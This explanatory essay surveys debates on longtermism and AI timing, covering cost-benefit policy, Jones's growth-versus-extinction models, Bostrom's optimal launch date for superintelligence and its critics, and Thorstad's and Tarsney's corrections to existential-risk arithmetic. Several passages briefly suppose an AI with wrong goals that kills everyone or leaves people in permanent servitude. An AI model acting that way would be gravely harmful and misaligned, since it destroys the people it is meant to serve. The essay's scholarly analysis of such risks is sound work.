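Shulman and Thornley have another reason for leaving future generations out of the calculation. They think the best-known longtermist argument goes too far because it would justify extreme sacrifices by present people for tiny reductions in existential risk. On Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives, reducing that risk by one in a trillion would save 10,000 future lives in expectation. At $10 million a life, that would be worth $100 billion, though it would save less than a hundredth of one present life in expectation.

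A government that followed the longtermist argument might raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for ever smaller gains in safety. It might also block new medicines because the research carried a tiny risk. Voters would remove that government, so Shulman and Thornley conclude that a democracy can't base its policy on longtermism. They want longtermists to campaign for cost-benefit analysis instead.

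Ord disagreed in a public reply. Someone who sees humanity as a partnership between generations may think it especially bad to be the generation that ends it, without thinking that preventing this justifies every possible sacrifice. People can also give future lives equal weight and still believe in limits on what a government may force its citizens to give up. Most of us think people in other countries matter equally, but few conclude that we must give them nearly everything we own.

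Ord added that longtermists' actual proposals are modest. In *The Precipice*, he suggested raising the world's spending on existential risk at least a hundredfold, from less than 0.001% of world output, and perhaps later to 1%. He thought this was not very different from Shulman and Thornley's programme, which he put at 2% of a year's US output.

They answered that they objected only to the argument from the enormous number of possible future people. They agreed that other longtermist arguments don't overshoot, but said that a government can't use them to work out how much an intervention must reduce the risk per $1 billion to be worth funding. They also pointed out that the $400 billion covers a decade, so on Ord's figure their programme costs about 0.2% of output a year, well below his later target.

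Ord is right that longtermists can consistently accept limits, though as Shulman and Thornley point out, a limit doesn't determine how much to spend. Cost-benefit analysis gives a clearer rule, but its answer is only as reliable as the estimate of what the money will achieve. A government that knows it should pay up to $11.8 million per life saved still has to guess whether its programme will save 18,000 lives or 900,000.

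### What only the long-run future can justify

Some measures do little for present people even if they work perfectly. Shulman and Thornley's main example is a refuge, a large shelter whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation. If a refuge had room for 10,000 people, and there were a 1% chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone outside, it would save an expected 100 lives, worth $1 billion at $10 million each. If it cost $10 billion, it would fail a cost-benefit test that counts only present people.

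However, if the survivors had an even chance of rebuilding, the refuge would also cut the risk of extinction by half a percentage point. Even if the future were worth only ten centuries of humanity's present well-being, that reduction would be worth five years of it. Nearly all of the refuge's value lies in the lives of people not yet born, so a person-affecting view leaves that part out.

Counting the long-run future would also change how governments divide their money. On Ord's estimates, a full-scale nuclear war is fifty times as likely this century as an existential catastrophe caused by one. Preventing nuclear war is an excellent way to save people now alive, but a government concerned mainly with the long run might move some of the money for that to reducing the risks from AI and engineered pandemics. It would also pay for safety measures that cost more than present people would gain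 from them.

Shulman and Thornley expect these differences to matter little at first, because so many cheap measures serve both purposes. Later measures also have less risk left to remove. In their example, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first probability, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but adding the other would remove only another quarter of a point.

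Even if only present people count, governments could still build refuges if citizens want them. A cost-benefit analysis can include what people will pay to uphold their moral commitments. The US Department of Justice, for example, counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay for wheelchair access. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year to protect the distant future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on it. Longtermists could try to raise that amount by persuasion, but should not press the government to spend more than citizens are willing to pay.

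Shulman and Thornley claim that this policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. That may be true, but the difference is small only in percentage points. If the future is worth 1,000 centuries like this one, forgoing a further 0.01-percentage-point reduction in risk loses as much expected value as ten years like the present.

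## Should a good future be reached sooner at greater risk, or later and more safely?

Delaying a dangerous technology until people know how to control it can make it safer, but anyone who dies in the meantime will never benefit from it. On Bostrom's 2003 figures, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of millions of years to someone who counts every possible future life. People alive today have only decades left, so they may well accept more risk for a shorter delay.

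### Is it good to bring progress forward?

In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord asks what humanity would gain from being a year ahead in everything, including science, wealth, institutions and moral norms. If life keeps getting better, being a year ahead would make almost every later year better than it would otherwise have been. But humanity will end one day, and Ord shows that the total gain depends on what ends it.

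If the date of humanity's end is fixed, because the Sun will burn out or an asteroid will hit, speeding up progress by a year replaces a year at today's quality of life with an extra year at the final quality, which could be much higher. But if history ends when someone invents a sufficiently deadly weapon, faster progress also brings that invention forward by a year, so humanity loses the year it skipped and gains no extra year at the end. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, where the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

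If life in the final year would be ten times as good as it is now, being a year ahead gains nine present years when the end date is fixed, and loses one when the end comes forward too. With a probability p that the end comes forward, the expected change in present years is

10 × (1 − p) − 1,

which is positive as long as p is below 90%. So faster progress can be worthwhile even if it will probably shorten history by a year. Ord doesn't estimate p, but he finds both kinds of ending very plausible. Progress might bring forward a nuclear war, the exhaustion of resources or a slow build-up of bureaucracy. It might also lengthen history, as in the growth model where getting rich sooner makes humanity safer. Ord would welcome a case for this, but he notes that progress can't remove much natural risk and seems to be adding larger risks of its own.

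Pure time preference can make faster progress look good even when it brings humanity's end forward. Suppose life improves by 1% a year and someone discounts the future at 3% a year. A very long future is then worth about 50 present years, and having it a year sooner adds 3% of that, or 1.5 years. Skipping the present year loses one year, so the net gain is half a year. Without discounting, she would count a net loss of one year. Ord finds this defense of progress troubling because the gain exists only if society cares less about the people who live last.

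People could also speed up only some kinds of progress, for example by improving institutions before weapons. But if advancing everything does harm and advancing the safe parts does good, then advancing the rest must do more harm than advancing everything. Ord accepts that this could be a reason to delay some science and technology.

### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) considers an AI that makes people much richer but might kill everyone. While it runs, consumption grows by 10% a year and the risk of extinction is 1% a year, a figure Jones chose for illustration. Society decides in advance how many years to run it. If humanity survives, people keep their higher consumption forever.

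A year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American, or six times the $40,000 that he or she consumes in a year. Running the AI for one more year therefore costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption, since it brings a 1% chance of losing something worth six times consumption. It raises consumption by 10%, so it is worthwhile. But as people get richer, they have more to lose by dying, and a further 10% does them less good. They should stop when

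value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk = 10.

How soon they reach this point depends on γ, the measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| γ | Rise in consumption before stopping | Years of running the AI | Extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic utility) | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

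With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, so it makes sense to keep gambling for a long time. When γ is 2, welfare has a ceiling, and on Jones's figures an average American is already six-sevenths of the way to it. Even unlimited wealth could make her life only a sixth better, so she has little reason to risk her life for it. Poorer people are further from the ceiling and could rationally accept more danger.

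The yearly risk matters just as much. If it were 2% instead of 1%, the growth rate divided by the risk would be five. That is less than the value of a year of life, which is already six years' consumption, so society should never switch the AI on, even with logarithmic utility.

In his second model, Jones asks how large a one-off risk of extinction society should accept to get the AI, if the alternative is ordinary growth of 2% a year forever. He also lets the AI cut mortality from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

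| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Halving mortality raises the acceptable risk so much because extra years of life don't run into the ceiling. Jones's planner gives each later year about 1% less weight, after allowing for births, and mortality takes away another 1%. A constant flow of good life is then worth 1/0.02 = 50 years. If mortality falls to 0.5%, it is worth 1/0.015, or about 67 years. A risk x is worth taking if

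(1 − x) × 67 > 50,

which means that x must be below 25%. Richer lives account for the few points above 25% in the bottom two rows.

The effect of making the planner more patient depends on whether AI also reduces mortality. When Jones lowers the discount rate with γ at 2, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because the planner gives more weight to the future that extinction would destroy. But if AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because all later generations would live longer and more people would be alive at any time.

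The 91% figure assumes that the only choice is between using the AI now and never using it. If society could wait fifty years and use it more safely, later generations would still get their long lives, and only people who died during the wait would miss out. A patient planner would then have a strong reason to wait. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) extends Jones's first model to allow a pause that makes the AI safer. A six-month pause that cuts the yearly risk from 1% to 0.9% can be worthwhile if extra consumption loses its value slowly, but otherwise the harm from delay usually outweighs the benefit of added safety. A lower discount rate makes long pauses more attractive. Houlden later found an error in his calculation of the best pause, and the corrected version has more cases in which pausing is worthwhile.

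### A gamble on much longer lives

Jones's planner counts people who are not yet born, but Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people now alive. He asks when they should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He compares launching it to risky heart surgery rather than Russian roulette, because a patient with a fatal condition may have good reason to take the risk. About 170,000 people already die every day, and without superintelligence everyone now alive will eventually die.

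Bostrom puts the average remaining life of people alive today at 40 years. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% of people would die each year, which gives an average of 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that launching it kills everyone at once. Launching now raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the condition is (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and x must be below one third. Doubling the quality of life after the launch would raise these limits to 98.6% and 66.7%.

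The 97% limit depends on what a successful launch would deliver. If there were only a 10% chance of 1,400 years and otherwise no gain, success would be worth 176 years on average, and the limit would fall to 77%. It would fall further if failure could be worse than death, for instance if the AI left people in permanent servitude. But Bostrom points out that an AI with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, so people could tolerate a higher probability of building one.

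### How long should present people wait?

A launch can almost always be delayed rather than abandoned. Safety research could make a later launch less dangerous, but some people would die during each year of delay. Bostrom assumes that 1 in 40 people die each year before the launch and 1 in 1,400 die each year after a successful one, and that safety work removes a constant fraction of the remaining risk each year.

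Suppose the risk is now 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting one year lowers it to 45%, and five percentage points of 1,400 years are worth 70 years of life. The wait also brings a 2.5% chance of dying first, which costs 0.025 × 0.5 × 1,400 = 17.5 years, so it is clearly worthwhile. Once the risk has fallen to 10%, another year removes only one point, worth 14 years, and costs about 31. By then people should already have launched. Bostrom's formula implies that the best moment comes when the risk has fallen to

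(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + s),

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after the launch, and s is the rate at which safety work lowers the risk. When the risk falls by 10% a year, s is about 0.105 and the formula gives 19%.

The table combines waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* with the level of risk that the formula gives for each rate of progress.

| Fall in risk per year | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% | Launch once risk is down to |
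|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | now | now | now | now | never | 97% |
| 1% | now | now | now | 14 years | 36 years | 69% |
| 10% | now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2 years | 1% |

Both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch. If the risk falls by 90% a year, researchers remove most of it within two years, and waiting longer gains little. If it falls by only 1% a year, waiting a year lowers a 50% risk by half a percentage point, which gains 7 years of life but loses about 17. The best launch date is latest when the initial risk is very high and progress is slow but not negligible.

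### Why impatience can work in either direction

At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 years of life are worth only about 1.8 times as much as 40 years, because most of the extra years are far in the future. People then have less to gain from a launch and about as much to lose, so they should wait longer. If safety never improved, a 50% risk would no longer be worth taking.

But discounting also gives a reason not to put off a better life. If life after the launch would be much better, the gain starts on the first day, and an impatient person wants it soon. The next table applies Bostrom's formulas to an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year.

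| Quality of life after the launch | Best wait without discounting | Best wait at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| Twice as good | 9.2 years | 6.7 years |
| Ten times as good | 9.1 years | 4.1 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait by about two years in the first row and shortens it by five years in the last. Without discounting, the quality of life hardly matters, because 1,400 years are already worth so much more than 40.

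People may also care less about their thousandth year than about their fiftieth. Few would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die at once, although the bet leaves their life expectancy unchanged. Bostrom allows for this with a curve from health economics, on which people would want at least a 60% chance of winning to take that bet. With life twice as good and a 3% discount rate, the curve lengthens the wait from 6.7 years to 8.4. The value of each extra year falls much more slowly on this curve than the value of extra consumption does on the ones Jones uses, so someone who sees little value in living beyond a few centuries should wait longer than Bostrom's tables suggest.

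### Hurry first, pause later

Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have built a system that could be launched, because researchers can then test that system and use it to help them. He therefore favours a "swift to harbor, slow to berth" approach, which means moving quickly towards the capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months after the system exists, by 25% over the next year, and by 5% a year for the five years after that. An initial risk of 20% would drop to about 10.5% in the first 1.3 years, but only to about 8% over the following five. The best pause is 1.3 years for that initial risk, 3.6 months for an initial risk of 5%, and 6.3 years for one of 80%. These figures assume a 3% discount rate and a life twice as good after the launch.

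The case for hurrying is more contentious. Suppose the system would normally be ten years away, and safety work would reduce the 20% risk by 5% a year during that time. If people could skip those ten years, then by Bostrom's calculation they should do so, pause for 1.3 years, and launch with a risk of about 10.5%. If they let the ten years pass and then paused for the recommended 3.6 months, the risk would be about 8.3%, but the launch would come nine years later. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 560 million people would die in those nine years. Launching earlier would add 2.1 points of risk, or an expected 170 million deaths among the 8 billion people alive today. Hurrying therefore benefits people alive today, but it adds 2.1 points to the risk that humanity loses its whole future.

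The case for hurrying also depends on safety progress speeding up once the system exists. If researchers needed ten years of theory before they could make sense of their tests, much of the benefit of a late pause would disappear. Bostrom also considers tests that reveal how dangerous the system is. People should then choose the launch date based on the results rather than fix it in advance, launching sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. This helps only if developers are willing to stop when a test goes badly.

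AI companies now face a choice of this kind. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argued for a slower pace in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, according to the news agency ANI.

Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. It might come too early, push development into secret military projects, or turn into a permanent ban. If computer hardware kept improving during the pause, progress afterward could be dangerously abrupt. He sees fewer of these problems when a leading company uses its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he thought in 2026 that any lead was only a few months, so most of the longer pauses in his tables would need governments or rival companies to cooperate.

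Waiting would also lead to fewer deaths if medicine could slow ageing without superintelligence. In the same scenario, with an initial risk of 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years at today's death rates. If death rates fell to those of healthy 20-year-olds before the launch, the best pause would be 6.3 years, or about 15 years with a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%. Anyone who finds the surgery analogy convincing therefore has a good reason to fund research on ageing, which could save many of the same lives without the risk from superintelligence.

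### Would people accept this gamble?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that most people care about many things besides how long and how well they live. He doubts that they would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for the chance to live to a thousand. He also thinks that anyone planning to launch superintelligence should first get the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. This is a weakness in the surgery analogy, because a patient can refuse an operation, while a single launch would affect everyone, including people who had refused.

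Bostrom discusses people's concern for their families. An old woman might want to launch soon for her own sake but prefer to wait because her grandchildren have time to spare, while her grandchildren might want to launch sooner so that she lives to see it. He thinks these concerns roughly cancel out. That may be true of love between living relatives, but it doesn't cover the wish that humanity should continue. Someone who wants there to be people in the year 3000 has a reason for caution that no opposite wish cancels. Bostrom acknowledges such preferences but leaves them outside his analysis.

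The average of 40 remaining years also hides a conflict between young and old. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's undiscounted formula gives very different answers for different people:

- Someone with an average of 10 years left should want to launch in about four months, at a risk of 48%.
- Someone with an average of 70 years left should want to wait 14 years, until the risk is 11%.

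Even this understates the difference, because the formula uses a constant 1.4% chance of death each year for the second person. A real child's chance is far lower for decades, so she could reasonably wait much longer.

Bostrom recognises this conflict and adds that sick and poor people also have more to gain from an early launch of superintelligence. On his account, a society that prioritises the worst off should therefore hurry. But this depends on who counts as worst off. If everyone deserves about seventy years and further years matter little, the young have the stronger claim, because a failed launch could take away years that the old have already had. Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks long lives seem less valuable to us because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, most of whom would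 trade at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

Critics also find the bargain itself monstrous. Bostrom says in a footnote that his probability of doom could instead stand for the fraction of people who die. On that reading, the bargain could be a procedure that is certain to kill 97 of every 100 people and give the other three 1,400 years each. This would raise the group's total years of life from 4,000 to 4,200, but hardly anyone would call it an improvement. On an impersonal view, a 97% chance that everyone dies is even worse, because the procedure would at least leave some people to carry on.

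The gamble is arguably fairer than the procedure, since everyone faces the same odds and nobody dies for someone else's benefit, but the procedure would still seem monstrous if a random draw chose the three survivors and so gave everyone a 3% chance. A better defence of the gamble is that 97% is the limit only when the alternative is never to launch. When waiting makes the launch safer, the formula gives a much lower limit, such as 19% if the risk falls by 10% a year. That is still about a one in five chance of killing everyone, and many people who reject the procedure will reject this too. Jones notes a similar problem in his own model, which treats a 10% chance of extinction the same as the death of 10% of the population. He says people who see a difference may want to accept less risk.

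Bostrom insists that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, since it leaves out impersonal values and the problems of carrying out a pause. Haggstrom calls the stated restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause" and criticizes Bostrom for publishing this analysis while postponing the impersonal one. Haggstrom dreads the paper reaching policymakers. The calculations help work out what a person-affecting view implies, but a policymaker who used them alone would ignore everyone who might live later.

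### If future people count a little

Giving even a small weight to future people can greatly change the best launch date. Suppose the AI risk is again 50% and falls by 10% a year, while other dangers carry a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction until a successful launch removes them. Suppose also that if humanity survives, 8 billion future people will be alive at any time over the next million years. The table shows the launch date that maximises the life years of people now alive plus the weighted life years of future people, without discounting.

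| Weight of a future life year | Best wait | AI risk at launch | Chance that humanity survives | Average years left for people now alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.4 years | 19% | 81% | 910 |
| 0.01% | 10 years | 17% | 82% | 909 |
| 0.2% (1 in 500) | 18 years | 7% | 91% | 836 |
| 1% | 29 years | 2.3% | 95% | 681 |
| 100% | 38 years | 1% | 95% | 566 |

The lowest weight Mogensen would give a future person is roughly one in 500. That weight doubles the optimal wait and cuts the accepted risk by more than half. A weight of 1% triples the wait. Raising the weight from 1% to equal weight adds only nine years, because little AI risk remains by then.

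But with a 29-year wait, about 2.5 billion more people now alive would die before the launch than in the first row. The present population would give up most of the benefit Bostrom hopes for, on behalf of people who may never exist.

The length of the future matters as much as the weight given to future people. If the future lasted only 10,000 years, future people would have to count fully to justify the 29-year wait. With Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, a weight of about 1 in 12,500 would be enough.

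People who give future generations full weight don't always have to be so cautious, because other dangers could end humanity while it waits. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* points out that if superintelligence would remove those dangers, delay lowers total existential risk only when the AI risk is high compared with them. If the other dangers came to 1% a year instead of 0.1%, then with full weight on a very long future, the best wait would fall from 38 years to about 17, and the acceptable AI risk would rise from 1% to about 9%. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also warned that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk, so a developer who thinks only of the living may launch well before the best time for the long-run future.

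## Can a small chance of affecting an immense future outweigh a sure benefit today?

Giving future people even a little weight can justify waiting much longer to launch superintelligence, because there could be so many of them. Multiplying a tiny chance of preventing extinction by that many lives can also make it look better than saving lives for certain.

Greaves and MacAskill (2021) accept this result in *The case for strong longtermism*. They argue that in the most important decisions people face today, such as how a society spends its money, the best options are those that do the most good in the far future, which they define as starting about a century from now.

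### The strong longtermist calculation

Greaves and MacAskill first estimate how many people will live in the future. If humanity stays on Earth for a million years, with 10 billion lives per century, there will be 10¹⁴. If it settles the Milky Way, there could be 10³⁶. The expected number depends mostly on the largest possibilities. A 0.01% chance of settling the Milky Way adds 10³² people to the expected number, while a 50% chance that nobody will live after us only halves it.

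They conclude that any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴. For readers who distrust a figure that depends on unlikely scenarios, they repeat their calculations with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴. The 10¹⁴ figure leaves out space settlement and conscious computer programs.

Their benchmark for present-day charity is bed nets, which save a life from malaria for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They compare this with defences against pandemics:

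- The risk that a pandemic will cause extinction in the next hundred years is about 1 in 22,000, an average of two published estimates.
- Spending $250 billion on health systems would cut that risk by 1%, or about 1 in 2.2 million.
- Each $100 therefore cuts it by about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁶.
- With 10¹⁸ future lives at stake, $100 saves about 200 of them in expectation.

The table gives the expected number of lives saved per $100 for this and two other programmes.

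| Programme | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets (present lives only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Pandemic defences | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On the lowest estimate of future lives, bed nets easily beat asteroid detection and narrowly beat pandemic defences. AI safety comes out ahead on every estimate, but its inputs have the weakest support. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. Together, these assumptions imply that $1 billion lowers the probability of catastrophe by at least one in 100,000. They acknowledge having no hard quantitative evidence for figures like these.

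### Thorstad's three corrections

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that estimates of the value of reducing existential risk can be several orders of magnitude too high, even if future lives count as much as present ones.

The first mistake is to confuse the risk in one period with the cumulative risk, which is the chance of a catastrophe at any time in humanity's future. Bostrom calculates that cutting existential risk by one millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives, because 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸. But there will be 10¹⁶ future lives only if humanity lasts another ten million centuries. To have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long, humanity would have to keep the risk below about two in a million per century, roughly 100,000 times lower than Ord's estimate for this century. People today may be able to make their own century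 safer, but they can't make thousands of later generations do the same. Cutting this century's risk reduces the cumulative risk by the same amount only if later centuries are safe anyway.

The second mistake is to leave out background risk, the risk from everything the programme doesn't address. If humanity escapes a pandemic, a nuclear war may still destroy it.

Thorstad shows the effect of both mistakes on a well-known estimate by the biosecurity researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, which is also the source of the pandemic figures above. They assume that 10 billion people will live on Earth for a million years, a total of 10¹⁶ years of life. In one of their models, the risk of extinction from a biological catastrophe is between 0.005% and 0.014% per century, and $250 billion cuts it by 1%. At the lower risk, the money saves

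0.01 × 0.00005 × 10¹⁶ = 5 billion years of life,

at $50 each. If the total risk from all causes is 20% per century, however, getting through this century is worth only five centuries of life for 10 billion people, or 5 × 10¹² years. The same money then saves 2.5 million years of life, at $100,000 each.

| Total risk per century | Years of life at stake this century | Cost per year of life saved |
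|---|---|---|
| None after this century | 10¹⁶ | $18 to $50 |
| 1% | 10¹⁴ | $1,800 to $5,000 |
| 20% | 5 × 10¹² | $35,000 to $100,000 |

At a 20% risk, the cost of saving a year of life through pandemic defences rises about 2,000-fold. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100, so the defences go from being better value than these charities to hundreds of times worse. If the defences also cut biological risk by 1% in every later century, the cost would be $7,100 to $20,000, still far more than $100.

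The same correction reduces the 10¹⁴ future lives in the last column of the earlier table to 5 × 10¹⁰. Pandemic defences then save about 0.00001 lives per $100. AI safety saves 0.05, still twice as many as bed nets. So Thorstad's first two corrections don't overturn Greaves and MacAskill's strongest example, unless their guess about what $1 billion would achieve is also too high.

### How many people will there be?

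The third mistake is to assume that the population will stay near the largest number that the Earth, or the galaxy, could support. Women now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than five in 1965, and the population will shrink if that average falls below about two and stays there. Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which the average settles at 1.66. In that case, even if nothing kills humanity off, no more than 20 to 30 billion people will be born after us, which is less than a three-thousandth of 10¹⁴.

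If this is right, encouraging larger families might increase the number of future lives more than preventing extinction would. A war or famine that left many survivors could also prevent a tenth or a hundredth as many future lives as extinction would, which makes it much more important relative to extinction than Parfit thought.

Groups that have many children might eventually reverse the decline by making up a growing share of the population. Thorstad replies that birth rates are falling quickly even in these groups, and that children don't reliably copy the size of their parents' families. He also doubts that technology will help much, since birth rates fell while washing machines and disposable nappies made raising children easier. But he accepts that conscious computer programs could be different, because their makers might design them to multiply.

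Nobody can predict birth rates for thousands of years, so it would be a mistake to rely on this projection alone. Even a 1% chance that the population holds at 10 billion for a million years would add 10¹² expected lives, more than thirty times as many as in the projection. But the gain is this large only if the hazard rate is very low. If the hazard rate were 20% per century, the same 1% chance would add only about 400 million expected lives.

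### Will the effects last?

Even an action that succeeds may later stop making a difference. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, models this with "exogenous nullifying events". If an action saves civilisation, a later catastrophe might destroy it anyway. Or, if the action had failed and humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have taken humanity's place anyway.

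Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. A public health programme provides 10,000 years of healthy life. A safety programme provides nothing in the near term, but raises the probability that civilisation survives the next thousand years by a small amount p. Its value is

p × the sum, over every later year t, of (value on Earth + value around other stars) × e⁻ʳᵗ,

where r is the yearly rate of nullifying events and e⁻ʳᵗ is the probability that none has happened by year t. He chooses the other figures to be cautious:

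- p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. If all human work over the next thousand years could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point, this is the share that $1 million would buy.
- Life on Earth is worth 6 billion healthy years per year, about as much as today.
- In a thousand years, people start to settle other stars, spreading in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light. Each star adds 300 million healthy years per year.

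He leaves r unspecified because nobody knows how stable a distant civilisation would be. The table gives the safety programme's value as a multiple of the health programme's.

| Nullifying events per year | If people settle other stars | If they stay on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 1 million | 47 million | 0.01 |
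| 1 in 100 million | 450 billion | 1.2 |

With space settlement, the safety programme is the better choice if r is below 0.0135% a year, or about 1.3% per century. Without settlement, r would have to be below about one in 80 million a year. The thresholds differ so much because the number of settled stars grows with the cube of time, so a longer-lasting effect also reaches a much bigger civilisation.

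The speed of settlement matters for the same reason. Thorstad thinks people would take about a thousand years to fill each new planet before moving on to the next, which would slow settlement to a two-hundredth of the speed of light. The safety programme would then be the better choice only if r were below about 0.15% per century.

The poor result for a civilisation that stays on Earth depends heavily on Tarsney's cautious estimate of p. If $1 million bought a one in 10 billion improvement in the chance of survival, and the solar system eventually supported a hundred times as much value as it does today, the safety programme would be the better choice whenever r was below 0.6% a year. Tarsney also suspects that reforms of institutions or values are easier to undo than extinction is, so their effects would fade faster. This is a reason to prefer work on survival to work on flourishing, unless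 later people would find the reform very hard to reverse.

These comparisons treat r as known. When Tarsney allows for uncertainty, the safety programme looks much better. Even if there is only a one in 1,000 chance that people will settle other stars, and only a one in 1,000 chance that r would then be as low as one in a million a year, the safety programme is worth about 47 times as much as the health programme. He regards these probabilities as conservative, although one reviewer of the paper might have put the chance of very fast settlement, or of vast numbers of simulated minds, as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

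But nearly all of this value comes from one unlikely case, in which the $1 million saves civilisation, people settle the stars and the result lasts. The probability of all three is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 10⁻⁶ = 2 × 10⁻²⁰, or one in 50 billion billion. The probability would be much larger on less cautious assumptions, such as that $1 million buys a one in 10 million improvement and that a large, stable civilisation is more likely than not. Tarsney therefore concludes that the case for longtermism survives doubts about prediction, but that it may require us to act on absurdly small chances.

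### Fanaticism

Suppose we could either save 1,000 people for certain or take a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million people in expectation, a thousand times as many as the safe option. But it will almost certainly save nobody, and the 1,000 people we could have saved will die. Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that, for any sure benefit and any chance, however small, a large enough prize makes the gamble better. Greaves and MacAskill, who give this example, think that intuitively it is at least permissible to save the 1,000. They consider this problem one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail.

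Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, argues that we should accept the gamble because every way of avoiding it is worse. One of his arguments starts with a trade that seems obviously good: giving up the certainty of saving 1,000 people for a 99% chance of saving 10,000. Each later trade also seems good, since it offers 99% of the previous chance of saving ten times as many people. But after about 2,750 trades, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a trillion. Someone who prefers the first option to the last must refuse one of these trades or, as Harris explains in a summary of the paper, accept that a series of improvements can leave us worse off.

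Rejecting fanaticism also has stranger consequences. A theory that does so must either treat high-stakes choices differently from low-stakes choices with the same structure, or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. What it recommends can also depend on remote events that our choice doesn't affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. For example, if there is a ceiling on how much total value can matter, saving a quintillion people is worth less when past civilisations have already brought the total closer to that ceiling. We would then need archaeological evidence to decide whether to fund AI safety. Finally, such a theory can imply that we shouldn't prefer a gamble even though we know we would prefer it if we learned more, whatever we learned. Wilkinson defends the Egyptian argument against later objections in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

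These are serious problems, but they don't make the gamble attractive. Someone may be more confident that we should save the 1,000 than that any of Wilkinson's principles holds in every case. A summary of Tarsney's paper *Against Anti-Fanaticism* also describes a middle position, which he calls permissivism. On this view, our preferences between some options are incomplete, so we don't have to be either fanatical or opposed to fanaticism.

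### Ignoring very small probabilities

The simplest alternative to fanaticism is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. This rules out the one in a trillion gamble, but the threshold seems arbitrary, and the result depends on how we divide up our choices. Wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion. A driver who ignored chances that small would never wear a seat belt on such short trips. But over a lifetime of half a million one-mile trips, wearing it would reduce her total risk by roughly one in 2,000.

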